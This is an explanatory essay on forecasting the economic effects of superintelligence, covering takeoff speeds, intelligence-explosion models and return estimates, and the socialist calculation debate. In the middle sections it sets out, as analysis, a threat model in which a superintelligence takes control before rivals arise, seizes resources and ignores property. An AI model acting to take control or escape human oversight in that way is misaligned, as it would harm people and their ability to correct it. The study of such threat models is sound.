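# Can the Economic Effects of Superintelligence Be Forecast if It Arrives Abruptly?

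## Which superintelligence is meant, and what would it be to forecast its effects?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of cognitive work. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the word. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers argue about what one would do to growth, wages and prices. Some of them think the argument is confused, because a machine able to remake the world might leave no economy in which to measure those things. They and the people who try to forecast the effects often mean different things by the same words.

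The words "almost every kind" in the definition exclude systems that outperform people only at particular tasks. Computers have done that for decades, and a chess program that no grandmaster can beat is still useless for drafting a contract. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) separates narrow AI, which works only in specific domains, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI, perhaps as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The comparison gives a rough sense of the gap, but nobody has a scale for measuring it.

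### One explosion and three singularities

The idea that machines might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

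The word "unquestionably" is doubtful. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the matter as an open problem about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If each gain takes far more effort than the last, the loop peters out and AI changes little, but if gains lead to larger gains, it runs away. There may also be several loops. Rendall and colleagues mention AI that improves algorithms, AI that improves chips and AI that helps to produce chips at scale. Anything that involves chip factories is likely to move more slowly than software.

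"Singularity" is a looser word. In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it for the point beyond which we cannot predict the future. He argued that models based on human history stop working once minds greater than ours drive events.

Other writers use the word for a general speed-up of economic growth or technology. Yudkowsky warns against confusing that speed-up with Good's explosion. His example is an economy modelled by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, so money buys skilled workers as easily as it buys machines. World output in the model doubles within months, but no mind in it is smarter than a living human.

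In mathematics, "singularity" has a still narrower meaning. A quantity has a finite-time singularity if it grows past every finite limit before a fixed date T. For example, x = 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years, equals 1 a year before T and 10 a tenth of a year before T. A quantity that grows exponentially, by contrast, is finite on any given date, however large it eventually becomes. Some growth equations have solutions with a finite-time singularity. No real economy produces an infinite amount of anything, so a modeller who obtains such a date has learned that growth accelerates in the model and that some assumption must stop holding before T.

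Distinguishing the senses of "the singularity" resolves some disputes. An economist who expects 30 percent growth after "the singularity" means the speed-up, while a critic who replies that nobody can forecast past it means Vinge's horizon. Both could be right, because they are describing different events.

### Remaking the world, or doing some tasks very well

Bostrom defines superintelligence by its ability at cognitive work, which leaves open what the machine could do with that ability. A singularity-creating superintelligence can remake the world by its own actions, so that earlier trends and institutions are no longer a guide. Besides intellect, it would need some way to turn plans into factories, weapons, money or persuaded people, and there would have to be no rival or overseer strong enough to stop it. A superintelligence that its makers kept confined, or one of several that held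 each other in check, would meet Bostrom's definition but might not create a singularity. People disagree about whether either arrangement could last.

Limited AI systems, by contrast, are superhuman at some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but stay under human direction and cannot remake the world by themselves. Ordinary economics can study them, since firms buy them, workers use them and researchers can compare those who have them with those who don't. All the economic data so far come from systems short of superintelligence. A finding that coding assistants raised programmers' output, for example, bears on a singularity-creating superintelligence only if that machine would act in the economy as a better and cheaper coding assistant.

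### The official "Super Intelligence"

American readers may also confuse superintelligence with the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on the White House's site. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the full text printed by Hindustan Times, the new term means whatever federal law already means by "artificial intelligence". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines that as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives, which would seem to include a spam filter.

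The order thus changed the name but not the scope of the law, as Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains. The phrase already had an older meaning, which Croxton (2026) discussed alongside the new one in *'Super Intelligence'* the week before the signing. So a Federal Reserve speech that offers scenarios for "super intelligence" is about AI in general, and is not evidence of what the central bank expects from a machine that outclasses every human.

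Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, his bill targets AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or that could threaten humanity. This is fairly close to Bostrom's sense of the term, and much narrower than the executive order's definition, which would cover even spam filters.

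The official meaning may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider, which put the deadline in late November 2026. By early December, no news reports of a proposal had appeared. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, because the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be made public, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes. A new definition might not match Bostrom's, since it has to reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section, which describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity".

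Companies may also start using the term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) quotes the president's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission will soon make it mandatory, though neither the White House nor the commission gave details. If that happens, the number of company reports that mention "super intelligence" will not be evidence that superintelligence is near.

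### Output and its growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Because only final goods count, a baker's flour is counted once, in the price of the loaf. World output is the sum of GDP across all countries. GDP measures production, not accumulated wealth or welfare, and it does not show who receives the income. It also leaves out unpaid work at home and most of what people get free online.

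Statisticians calculate real GDP by removing the effect of price changes, so that one year can be compared with another. This adjustment becomes tricky when a technology makes some things almost free. Suppose households spend half their money on things that machines can make and half on things that machines can't. If the machine-made half becomes ten times cheaper, the old basket costs 55 percent of what it did. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the old basket costs just over 50 percent, so a thousandfold difference in technology changes the result by only about five percentage points. Statisticians who keep updating the basket, as those in the United States do, would get a different figure, which depends on how people shift their spending. The same physical change can therefore yield quite different growth rates.

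Growth rates are also easy to misread because they compound. At a yearly growth rate of g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times the start |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Economists who write about AI often use "explosive growth" to mean growth of around 30 percent a year or more, about ten times today's rate. Output doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth, but would increase almost ten thousand times over the same period at 30 percent.

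### Abrupt and gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is abrupt if it takes days to months and gradual if it takes years or decades, though authors draw the lines in different places. In Bostrom's scheme, as summarised by the research project AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

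Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a test of takeoff speed based on output instead of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A companion version uses an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, who defends the slow view, still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

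Even a "slow" takeoff is fast by current standards, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the world economy's present rate. *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 percent of human output. If human output is one unit, the total rises from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, a little over 1 percent. Over those four years the total rose from 1.01 units to 2, and ordinary growth in human output pushes the increase past a doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although AI went from about 1 percent of the world economy to three quarters of it in five years.

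Anyone with output statistics could apply Christiano's test. But it gives no result if output never doubles within a year, for instance because a superintelligence ends ordinary production first. It can also miss advances in laboratories. If regulation and habit slow the use of AI, machines could become far more capable while output keeps growing at its old pace.

Takeoff can also be measured as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. On that measure, *What a Compute Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff* puts the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 25 percent, if AGI arrives by 2100. The figure drops to about 10 percent when only the tasks of AI research are counted, because the author expects AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy, and so the measured period starts earlier. A probability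 of "fast takeoff" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecast defines when takeoff begins.

### What would count as a forecast

People who ask for the economic effects of superintelligence usually want a point forecast, a value with a date. Yudkowsky retells a famous example from physics. In 1942 Enrico Fermi calculated that a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago would reach a self-sustaining chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers, which he could do because he understood neutrons. If he had only extended the curve of past readings, he might have caused a disaster. Nobody understands intelligence as Fermi understood neutrons, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect such precise predictions about AI, but he hopes for answers to coarser questions, such as whether self-improvement would run away at all.

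Weaker statements than Fermi's can still be useful. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster predicts what would happen if a named assumption held, without claiming that it will. For example, if machines can do every task in an occupation for a tenth of the wage, and nothing stops employers from using them, pay in that occupation will fall. A bound sets a limit on what could happen. For example, a superintelligence could draw no more electricity in its first hour than existing generators and batteries can deliver. This assumes that nobody can build a power station in an hour, but few people would contest that. A scenario is a coherent story about how events might go, with no probability attached.

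A reasonable standard is that a statement about the effects of superintelligence is meaningful if it rules something out and someone could check it later or act on it now. "Superintelligence will transform the economy" fails this standard because a boom, a collapse and a world without money would all confirm it. A scenario on its own rules out very little, perhaps only the claim that such a future is impossible. But a finance ministry can use a scenario to test whether its pension system would fail, and the result is a conditional forecast the ministry can act on. However, a conditional forecast can't be checked if its assumption never comes true.

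A point forecast of world GDP one year after an abrupt takeoff rules out nearly every other outcome, which is normally a virtue. But checking it would require prices, a statistical office and a reason to care about the answer, and a singularity-creating superintelligence might leave none of these. The forecast could then be useful only beforehand, for example to someone deciding today how much to save, and that person would want a reason to believe the number.

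## Is it a mistake to ask what superintelligence would do to the economy?

Some people who expect superintelligence think that anyone who asks about its economic effects has misunderstood what it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a version of this complaint in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. He writes that venture capitalists sometimes ask how MIRI would commercialize a true AI if it built one, and he calls this a "framing problem".

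Yudkowsky thinks people picture intelligence as skill at exams, when they should picture the ability that let humans tame fire, eradicate smallpox and walk on the moon. That ability also produced money, which works only among creatures who believe in it. On this view, an investor who asks how a superintelligence will earn revenue is mistaking the ability that created markets for a product to sell in them.

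### The argument in steps

The full argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The first superintelligence has no rival. It takes control of the world before anyone can stop it or build another.
2. It pursues goals, and it is capable enough to achieve them.
3. It needs neither trade nor prices. It can take resources without paying for them, and it has better ways to gather information.
4. Its goals alone therefore decide how the world turns out. If they match what is good for people, the result is utopia, and otherwise it is ruin.
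5. "The effect on the economy" therefore has no content of its own. Once you know the goals, there is nothing left for an economist to forecast.

The conclusions follow fairly well if the premises are true. The second premise may look weak, because somebody might build a superintelligence that only answers questions. Proponents reply that the best use of such a machine would be to ask it how to build one that acts on good values, so a goal-directed superintelligence would soon follow.

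They also tend to use "superintelligence" to mean something close to the most capable agent that could exist. Bostrom's definition requires much less. A machine could greatly exceed the best humans at almost all cognitive work and still be better off buying copper than seizing it, because seizing things starts fights and breaks equipment. The third premise is therefore a further claim about what the machine could do, which doesn't follow from the definition.

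An abrupt arrival matters most to the first premise. Let L be the time between the first superintelligence and the second, and let C be the time the first one needs to take control. The premise can be true only if C is shorter than L. With a lead of six months, a superintelligence that could take control in a week would have no rival, but one that first had to spend three years building chip factories probably would. Some who make the argument say that it is compatible with a gradual takeoff. They are right that AI could improve slowly for decades before the last step, but the last step still has to be fast. (They also expect that two superintelligences which arose together would strike a bargain and act as one, which is a separate dispute.)

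Speed matters to the third premise too. A new superintelligence would probably start out in somebody's data centre, with no power station of its own and no machines to do physical work. Until it had its own means of production, it would have to get what it needed by buying, borrowing, stealing or persuading, and buying and borrowing are ordinary economic transactions. This period might not show up in any statistics if it lasted a few days, but ten years would be a substantial stretch of economic history.

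### The transition and the end point

Many questions about superintelligence and the economy are about that decade. In one online exchange, a critic cited someone's question as an example of the confusion. The person who asked it replied that they meant the transition, which seemed likely to take years, with machines only a little above human level for part of that time. The critic admitted misreading the question and agreed that the period would be important.

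Defenders of the economic question also compare their critics to Karl Marx. Marx refused to plan a communist economy because he believed that the laws of history would produce one after capitalism fell. When the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917, they had little guidance on how to run factories or feed cities. They requisitioned grain and tried to do without money, then allowed markets again in 1921, amid famine and revolt. People who trust an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals match what is good for people) to sort everything out may also be leaving too little guidance on how to run an economy.

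The comparison with Marx is only partly fair. Marx expected a good outcome, while many people who call the economic question confused expect ruin by default and want everyone to work on shaping the machine's goals instead. They can also say that the superintelligence would do the planning in their utopia. But that planner doesn't exist during the transition, so the comparison is much harder to reject for that period.

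Their main answer is that end points are easier to infer than paths. We can know that a hot cup of tea will cool to room temperature without tracing its molecules. One of the critics uses similar reasoning to predict that nearly all minds in a mature civilization would run on computers. Lighting a room moves vast numbers of particles to deliver a little information to somebody's eyes, and the same energy could support far more thinking. The prediction is a reasonable guess if minds care about efficiency, though some might prefer to keep their bodies and physical surroundings.

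The end point may depend on the conditions before superintelligence arrives, and the argument's own fourth step is a reason to think so. If the goals of the first superintelligence decide everything, then it matters a great deal who builds it, who funds it and how much of a hurry they are in. These are partly economic questions. For example, a forecast that competition between two companies will make them cut back on testing is substantive and bears on which end point we reach.

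There may also be outcomes between utopia and ruin. A superintelligence might serve people well in most respects but leave nearly all wealth with its owners. Critics of the economic question find this unlikely. They argue that good goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a superintelligence that doesn't have good goals is unlikely to have almost good ones. They add that people could ask an almost perfect superintelligence to correct its remaining fault, but the people able to ask might be the owners, who benefit from that fault.

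Even a utopia leaves some economic questions open. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers whether AI might change so much that property relations lose all meaning, with superintelligences ruling like benevolent gods. They might level out inequality at once, or first let the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. The post is not optimistic about this, because AI companies would have to tell their systems to use their own moral judgment. An economist could still describe the difference between those two utopias with an ordinary table of incomes.

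### Scarcity without a market

A more ambitious reply is that economics will survive any singularity because scarcity will. L Rudolf L's *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls the common claim that money won't matter after AGI "most likely completely incorrect". People who take this side point out that the universe has only so many atoms. They argue that somebody will have to decide what to do with them, and that there is an economy wherever people or machines make decisions about scarce resources.

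A small example shows how much of this is right. Suppose a superintelligence controls everything and has 100 units of energy to divide between computing and heating people's homes. It values x units of energy for computing at 4√x and y units for heating at 3√y, so each extra unit in either use is worth less than the one before. Its problem is to

maximize 4√x + 3√y, where x + y = 100.

At the best division, the last unit of energy must be worth the same in both uses, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving some energy from one to the other. The last unit is worth about 2/√x in computing and 1.5/√y in heating. Both equal 0.25 when x = 64 and y = 36. The total value is 32 + 18 = 50.

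Economists call the 0.25 a shadow price, the amount by which total value would rise if the planner had one more unit of energy. The planner can use it much as a company uses a market price. Suppose a telescope would take 10 units of energy. Diverting those units would reduce the value of computing and heating by a little over 2.5, so the planner should build the telescope only if it is worth more than that.

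Nobody in this example buys or sells anything. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has the same kind of problem when he divides his day between fishing and mending his hut. He has no market, but every hour of fishing still has an opportunity cost, which is the mending he could have done instead.

Great abundance wouldn't remove the shadow price either. With a hundred times as much energy, the price would fall to a tenth of its former level, or 0.025. It would reach zero only if the planner ran out of uses for energy. The scarcity reply therefore depends on wants outgrowing the available resources, as well as on the universe being finite.

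Scarcity implies allocation but not exchange. Exchange requires at least two parties who control different things and can refuse each other's offers. Defenders of the scarcity reply generally accept this and make an exception for a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival in the world. But that exception covers the case the critics have in mind. If nobody hires anyone, there are no wages to forecast, and nobody could calculate GDP without market prices to value the output.

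A statistician could still add up the singleton's output at shadow prices. National accountants already do something similar when they estimate the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes. But the total would measure success by the planner's standards. If the planner in the example placed no value on heating, it would put all 100 units into computing. Energy would still have a shadow price, now 0.2, so the statistician could still calculate a total even though the people in the unheated homes would freeze.

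### Could a planner know enough?

The third premise also includes the claim that a superintelligence wouldn't need prices for information. Economists argued about a similar claim for decades in the socialist calculation debate. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started it in 1920 by arguing that a state which owned all the land and factories would have no market for them, and so no prices. Without prices, it couldn't tell whether a new railway was worth the steel and labour. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could set trial prices, watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust. By the 1960s he thought a computer could find the prices by solving equations instead.

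The energy example is a miniature version of Lange's reply, since the planner finds the right price by calculation. But the planner in that example already knew how much computing and heating were worth. Friedrich Hayek, a former student of Mises, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a real planner could not learn such things. The relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, such as the shipper who knows which vessels are sailing half empty. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without hearing about the mine.

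People who think a superintelligence could do without markets answer Hayek by saying that it could ask everyone what they want. It could run enough copies of itself to talk with each person on Earth, let people enter their wishes into a computer at any time, or scan the brains of those who agreed to it. Distance wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since light can travel halfway round the planet in about a fifteenth of a second.

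People may not tell the truth when the planner asks what they need. If spare heating goes to whoever claims to be coldest, everybody has a reason to exaggerate. Prices discourage this because a buyer has to give something up. Economists have designed other procedures in which people do best by being honest. Suppose two households want the same battery, which is worth 10 credits to the first and 7 to the second. Each names a value, and the household that names the higher one gets the battery but pays the lower one. If both are honest, the first household pays 7 for something worth 10 to it. The second could win only by claiming more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7. Neither can gain by lying, but the procedure relies on credits that function as money.

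A superintelligence that relied on asking people what they want might therefore reinvent prices. It wouldn't have to if it could detect lies or read people's preferences from a scan. There is also some knowledge that nobody has yet. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering things, and people often don't know whether they want a new product until they can try it. A superintelligence could run its own trials, but it would have to wait for the results unless it could simulate people's reactions accurately.

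A superintelligent planner would have to keep checking its plans against events too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* discusses chaotic systems, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. Weather is one such system, and after about ten days simulations predict it less accurately than historical averages do. If errors in a system double every two days, measuring it a thousand times more precisely offsets about ten doublings, which adds only about twenty days of useful prediction. But markets have to cope with the same chaotic systems, so chaos is no reason to prefer them to a planner.

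Hayek's argument against central planning is probably weaker against a superintelligence than it was against a Soviet ministry. It also applies mainly to a planner trying to give people what they want. A superintelligence with other aims could ignore people's knowledge of their own wishes. It would still need to know about production, but it could learn that from its own factories, and copies of it that shared a goal would have no reason to exaggerate how much steel they needed. The calculation debate is therefore much more relevant to the utopian outcome than to the ruinous one.

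In the utopian case, a planner that could do without markets might still keep some. People may enjoy running shops or choosing how to spend an allowance, and a superintelligence that cared about them would take that into account. Trade might therefore continue even if, as the third premise holds, it were no longer needed.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Some people reject economic forecasts about superintelligence for a different reason: nobody can predict what a mind greater than their own would do. This doesn't fit well with the argument from goals, since "utopia or ruin, depending on the goals" is itself a prediction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, quotes Vernor Vinge on a story he never wrote, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied: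 "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The article nevertheless rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds greater than ours.

The standard counterexample is a chess game that Yudkowsky imagines in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their levels of skill apart. If asked to predict the next move, he would name the best one he could see, whichever player's turn it was. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and believes he can achieve it. Likewise, a passenger in a strange city can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing which turns the driver will take.

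Arbital has a cleverer version that involves Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you should expect a much harder game against Deep Blue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, and your prospects are worse than you believed. The same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that programmers who want a machine to play better than they do have to give up predicting its exact moves unaided. They can still become more confident about the final result.

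This helps economists less than it seems to. Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win, because winning is Kasparov's goal, but not how many pawns will be left on the board, which matters to Kasparov only as far as it helps him win. Wages, prices and GDP are probably more like the number of pawns. If a superintelligence wanted everyone to be well fed, we could predict that people would have enough to eat, but not the price of bread or even whether bread would have a price.

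We would also have to know the superintelligence's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, whereas AI companies train their systems on data and then have to infer the systems' goals from their behaviour. A forecast based on a superintelligence's goals is therefore conditional on it having those goals, which may be hard to tell in advance.

Forecasters who don't know a superintelligence's goal can still predict some of the means it would use, because very different goals often require the same means. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine that contains superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, a superintelligence with almost any large ambition could use energy, materials and computers. A forecast that an unchecked superintelligence would capture much more energy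 is therefore better founded than any forecast of its effect on wages.

The chess analogy has another limit. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Most economic models assume a similar constraint, that people own things and others have to pay to get them. An economics professor who commented on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* complains that fellow economists typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be people's tool. If that assumption holds, their models may work quite well. But a singularity-creating superintelligence could decide for itself whether to respect property, and a model that takes property for granted can't predict what it would decide.

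## How abruptly could superintelligence arrive?

The case for an abrupt arrival rests mostly on Good's loop, in which AI does AI research and the improved AI then does more of it. Whether the loop leads to runaway improvement depends on what Yudkowsky (2013) called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He illustrated this with the nuclear chain reaction in Fermi's Chicago pile.

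In a nuclear pile, each neutron leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes, which left plenty of time to shut it down. The growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had reached a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much growth it produces.

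Yudkowsky sketched three ways that AI could go. In the "fizzle", returns are poor because many search problems need exponentially more computing power for each further improvement. A million artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might then achieve only slightly more than one, and wouldn't be worth their cost. In the "combustion", each improvement leads on average to slightly more than one further improvement, as seems to happen in the world economy, where people already reinvest what they gain from discoveries. AI then raises growth gradually. In the "explosion", AI improves itself in ways that no human inventor could. It could rewrite its own software or get more servers without waiting for a new chip factory, whereas people never used the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

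Part of the evidence for an intelligence explosion came from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* doesn't seem to have needed ten times as much evolution as the step before it, so better minds may not get exponentially harder to make. This is weak evidence about software, because engineers and natural selection search for better designs in very different ways. Yudkowsky wanted all sides to state return curves precisely enough for evidence to count against them, and economists have since begun to do this.

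### An equation for the loop

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain why steady technological growth requires a growing number of researchers. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work one chip can do with it, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to more research effort. It is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, AI developers could remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then had to look for subtler improvements.

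With human researchers, a higher A slows its own growth, and only more researchers can make up for it. But if AI does the research, better software also increases the supply of researchers. With C chips, AI provides L = C × A units of labour, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

If λ exceeds β, progress accelerates even though nobody adds a chip or hires a person. If β exceeds λ, progress slows down.

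Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With λ − β = 0.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. The doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into about 93 months. With λ − β = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into 24 months. The table shows A as a multiple of its starting value.

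| λ − β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.5 | 183 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value | no finite value |

An equation for explosive growth can thus produce slow growth at first. After two years, software on a path to infinity (third row) is only about a fifth better than software whose progress is petering out (first row). A 20 percent measurement error could easily lead someone to mistake one for the other.

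Whether the takeoff is abrupt also depends on where superintelligence lies on the curve. With λ − β = 0.2, A takes almost four years to grow 32-fold, less than two to do so again, and less than one to do so a third time. Nobody knows how large an increase in A separates human-level AI from superintelligence, or whether any increase in A would be enough. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation really describes an explosion of labour. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

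### How large are the returns?

Economists estimate λ/β from past research. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the question of whether λ/β exceeds 1 more simply: if you double the research effort and keep the same chips, do the algorithms at least double in quality?

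Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, argue that the feedback from automating AI R&D could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with theirs and with estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

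| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | progress in various domains | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

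Most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from the estimates whether the loop would keep accelerating. The data don't justify being very confident that returns are far too low for that, or that they are high enough.

The ratio is also a poor guide to speed. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so the ratio is 1.2 and λ − β is only 0.1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, A reaches its singularity in about fifteen years. But the first doubling might be much faster, because many AI researchers could arrive at once. 80,000 Hours estimates that if AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could provide the equivalent of about 100 assistants for each human researcher at the frontier. In the equation, multiplying research labour by 100 speeds up progress by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. The first doubling then takes about three weeks, and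 A reaches its singularity in about eleven months. A sudden increase in the research workforce can therefore produce an abrupt takeoff even when the ratio is barely above 1.

Davidson's model includes some of the limits that would slow this down. In March 2025 he estimated that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten. The number of AI systems that the same chips can run has recently more than tripled each year, so three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, and they would also be more capable.

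### Better researchers or more of them

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks.

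An intelligence explosion requires AI both to take on more research tasks and to do more work per chip. If AI can do 90 percent of the research work but can't substitute for the remaining 10 percent, human researchers can spend all their time on that tenth. Research then goes at most ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. If AI instead learns to do more tasks but each chip does no more work than before, the same chips are spread over more tasks. A fixed supply of human and artificial researchers then has to find new ideas as they become harder to find.

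Tadepalli measures capability with the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires, whereas the return for efficiency is only 1.07.

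The capability figure relies on the assumption that research tasks are hard for AI because they are long. But choosing a good research question may take only an afternoon and still be harder than a month of programming. The figure could also be too low for predicting an explosion, because an AI with better research judgment than any human counts in the model only as a more efficient AI.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, but he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poorly known. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws, a result he considers more robust.

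Efficiency is also where the evidence conflicts most. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance that software became about 3.2 times more efficient each year. In another study, largely the same team retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, and that the rest amounted to only about 9 percent a year. No explosion occurred in the fifth of Tadepalli's draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

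### Chips and experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes many chips. The number of chips has grown along with the number of researchers, so a simple estimate of λ/β attributes to researchers some gains that came from more computing power.

Ho and Whitfill illustrate the effect by supposing that computing power has an exponent of about two thirds in the production of research and labour has the remaining third. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling labour raises research output by only about 26%. The return falls by a factor of three, so an estimate of 1.89 becomes 0.63. Of the ranges in the table, only those that extend above 3 would still allow an explosion.

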